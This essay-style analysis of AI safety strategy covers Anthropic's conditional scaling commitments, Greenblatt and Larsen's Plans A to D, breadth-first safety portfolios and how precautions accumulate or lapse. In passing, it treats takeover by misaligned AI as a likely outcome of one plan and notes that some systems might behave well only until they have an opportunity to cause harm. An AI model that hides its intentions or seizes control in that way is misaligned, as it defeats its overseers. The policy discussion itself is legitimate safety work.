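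Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its presence at the frontier makes its rivals noticeably safer. Other companies copied its policy and some copied its filters, which is some evidence that it does. The belief is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of plans by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the two give more weight to an alternative in which a leading company stops, lets others overtake it and gives its safety research to whoever builds the most powerful system. They think people might later see this as the obviously moral choice, but they expect chief executives to resist it strongly.

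The new conditions would often leave Anthropic free to continue. If it had four close rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, there would be about a 41 per cent chance that all four had them. If even one close rival lacked them, Anthropic has promised to explain its decision but not to delay, although this is when the one-try side most wants somebody to stop. The competitor conditions remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

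A conditional promise could still be valuable if every leading company made the same one and outsiders could check it. All the conditions could then be met at once, so no company would have to stop first. Karnofsky doubts that the present race is like this, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

Companies' actions later in 2026 give some support to both Karnofsky and his critics. OpenAI's strict controls on Astra show that a capability trigger can still affect a company's decisions, although the Hugging Face attack had made OpenAI more cautious. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's delay of its next training run may be too short to count, and the company chose it at the time rather than being bound by an earlier commitment. Mowshowitz had also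 written that he had more hope for stands that laboratories take now than for promises to take them later.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) offers a different kind of portfolio, which varies with the political will to act. The later work with Larsen uses the same letters.

Plan A needs the most cooperation. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the proposal a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly and safely. Even so, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

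Plan B involves less cooperation and could include sabotaging rival projects. In Plan C, a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and is willing to use that lead for safety. Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company keep improving its AI systems until they could take over AI research and safety work. It would then stop making them more capable and use most of the remaining lead to align them. Pausing then gives researchers the most help from AI, but the pause comes too late if controls fail earlier. In Plan D, the company keeps training stronger systems and its safety team can't stop it.

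Greenblatt and Larsen think the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They therefore want the company to use AI to make Plans A and B more likely, for example by developing ways to verify a treaty and demonstrating the dangers to governments. For the same reason, a funder could pay to develop these verification methods before any government wants a treaty.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from disagreement about the future rather than political will. They recommend policies that help whichever forecast is right, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They accept that open releases, which they favor, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Governments can adopt such policies while experts disagree, but a policy that helps in every possible future can still be far too weak in the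 worst one.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a similar argument for variety. It criticizes Google's 2025 safety plan for depending on at least eight conditions. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, all eight would hold only about 43 per cent of the time. By contrast, three independent measures, each with a 40 per cent chance of preventing a disaster on its own, would together succeed about 78 per cent of the time. The measures useful on both views are less independent, because reports, evaluations and shutdown drills all achieve little if nobody is willing to stop.

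### Cover for continued racing

People on the one-try side fear that a mixed portfolio makes a reckless race look responsible. Habryka says Anthropic's employees made working there socially acceptable by pointing to the company's scaling policy. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* concedes that even a good alignment plan might give people an excuse to go "full speed ahead", but argues that researchers should be honest about promising plans and that the possible benefit is worth the risk.

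How much this matters depends on whether the portfolio makes a halt less likely. Suppose a halt has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent with a halt and 20 per cent without one. The overall risk is then 15.5 per cent. If a mixed portfolio lowers the chance of a halt to 20 per cent but also cuts the risk without a halt to 15 per cent, the overall risk falls to 13 per cent. If it cuts the risk without a halt only to 18 per cent, the overall risk is 15.4 per cent, almost the same as before.

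Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would have stopped for long because of its own policy, so admitting this loses little. He adds that regulators should conclude they can't leave safety to companies. METR had also said in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough. His argument is a good reply to people who blame the new policy for preventing a pause, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to press for binding rules. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's efforts lag behind what its own argument requires. A company that uses mixed measures to argue against such rules would be doing what the one-try side fears.

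### Precautions that keep growing

People who hold the many-try view worry that officials who accept a few precautions will never stop adding more. Controls will accumulate if doubt is enough to impose them but removing them requires proof. Anthropic's biological safeguards show how this can happen. The company activated them because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

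These measures can also lead to stronger ones. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would not leave it to private companies. A limited slowdown could then end with the government taking over the AI companies.

Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to Plan A, reports a simpler objection in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*: many critics don't expect superintelligence soon, so they see no reason to give up much to delay it. If they are right about the timing, that is a good argument against a ten-year slowdown, but it is a weak one against shutdown drills or incident reports, which are already useful for today's models.

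Commercial and political pressure can weaken or undo precautions even while AI models become more capable. New York weakened its AI law before the law took effect, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks.

Lawmakers can also make a rule expire, as the draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have done after three years. Expiry works well for controls on familiar systems, because years of use provide evidence about them, but badly for controls on a system that might behave well only until it has an opportunity to cause harm. Governments could let controls on familiar models lapse unless somebody shows they are still needed, and keep controls on much more capable systems until somebody makes the case for lifting them.
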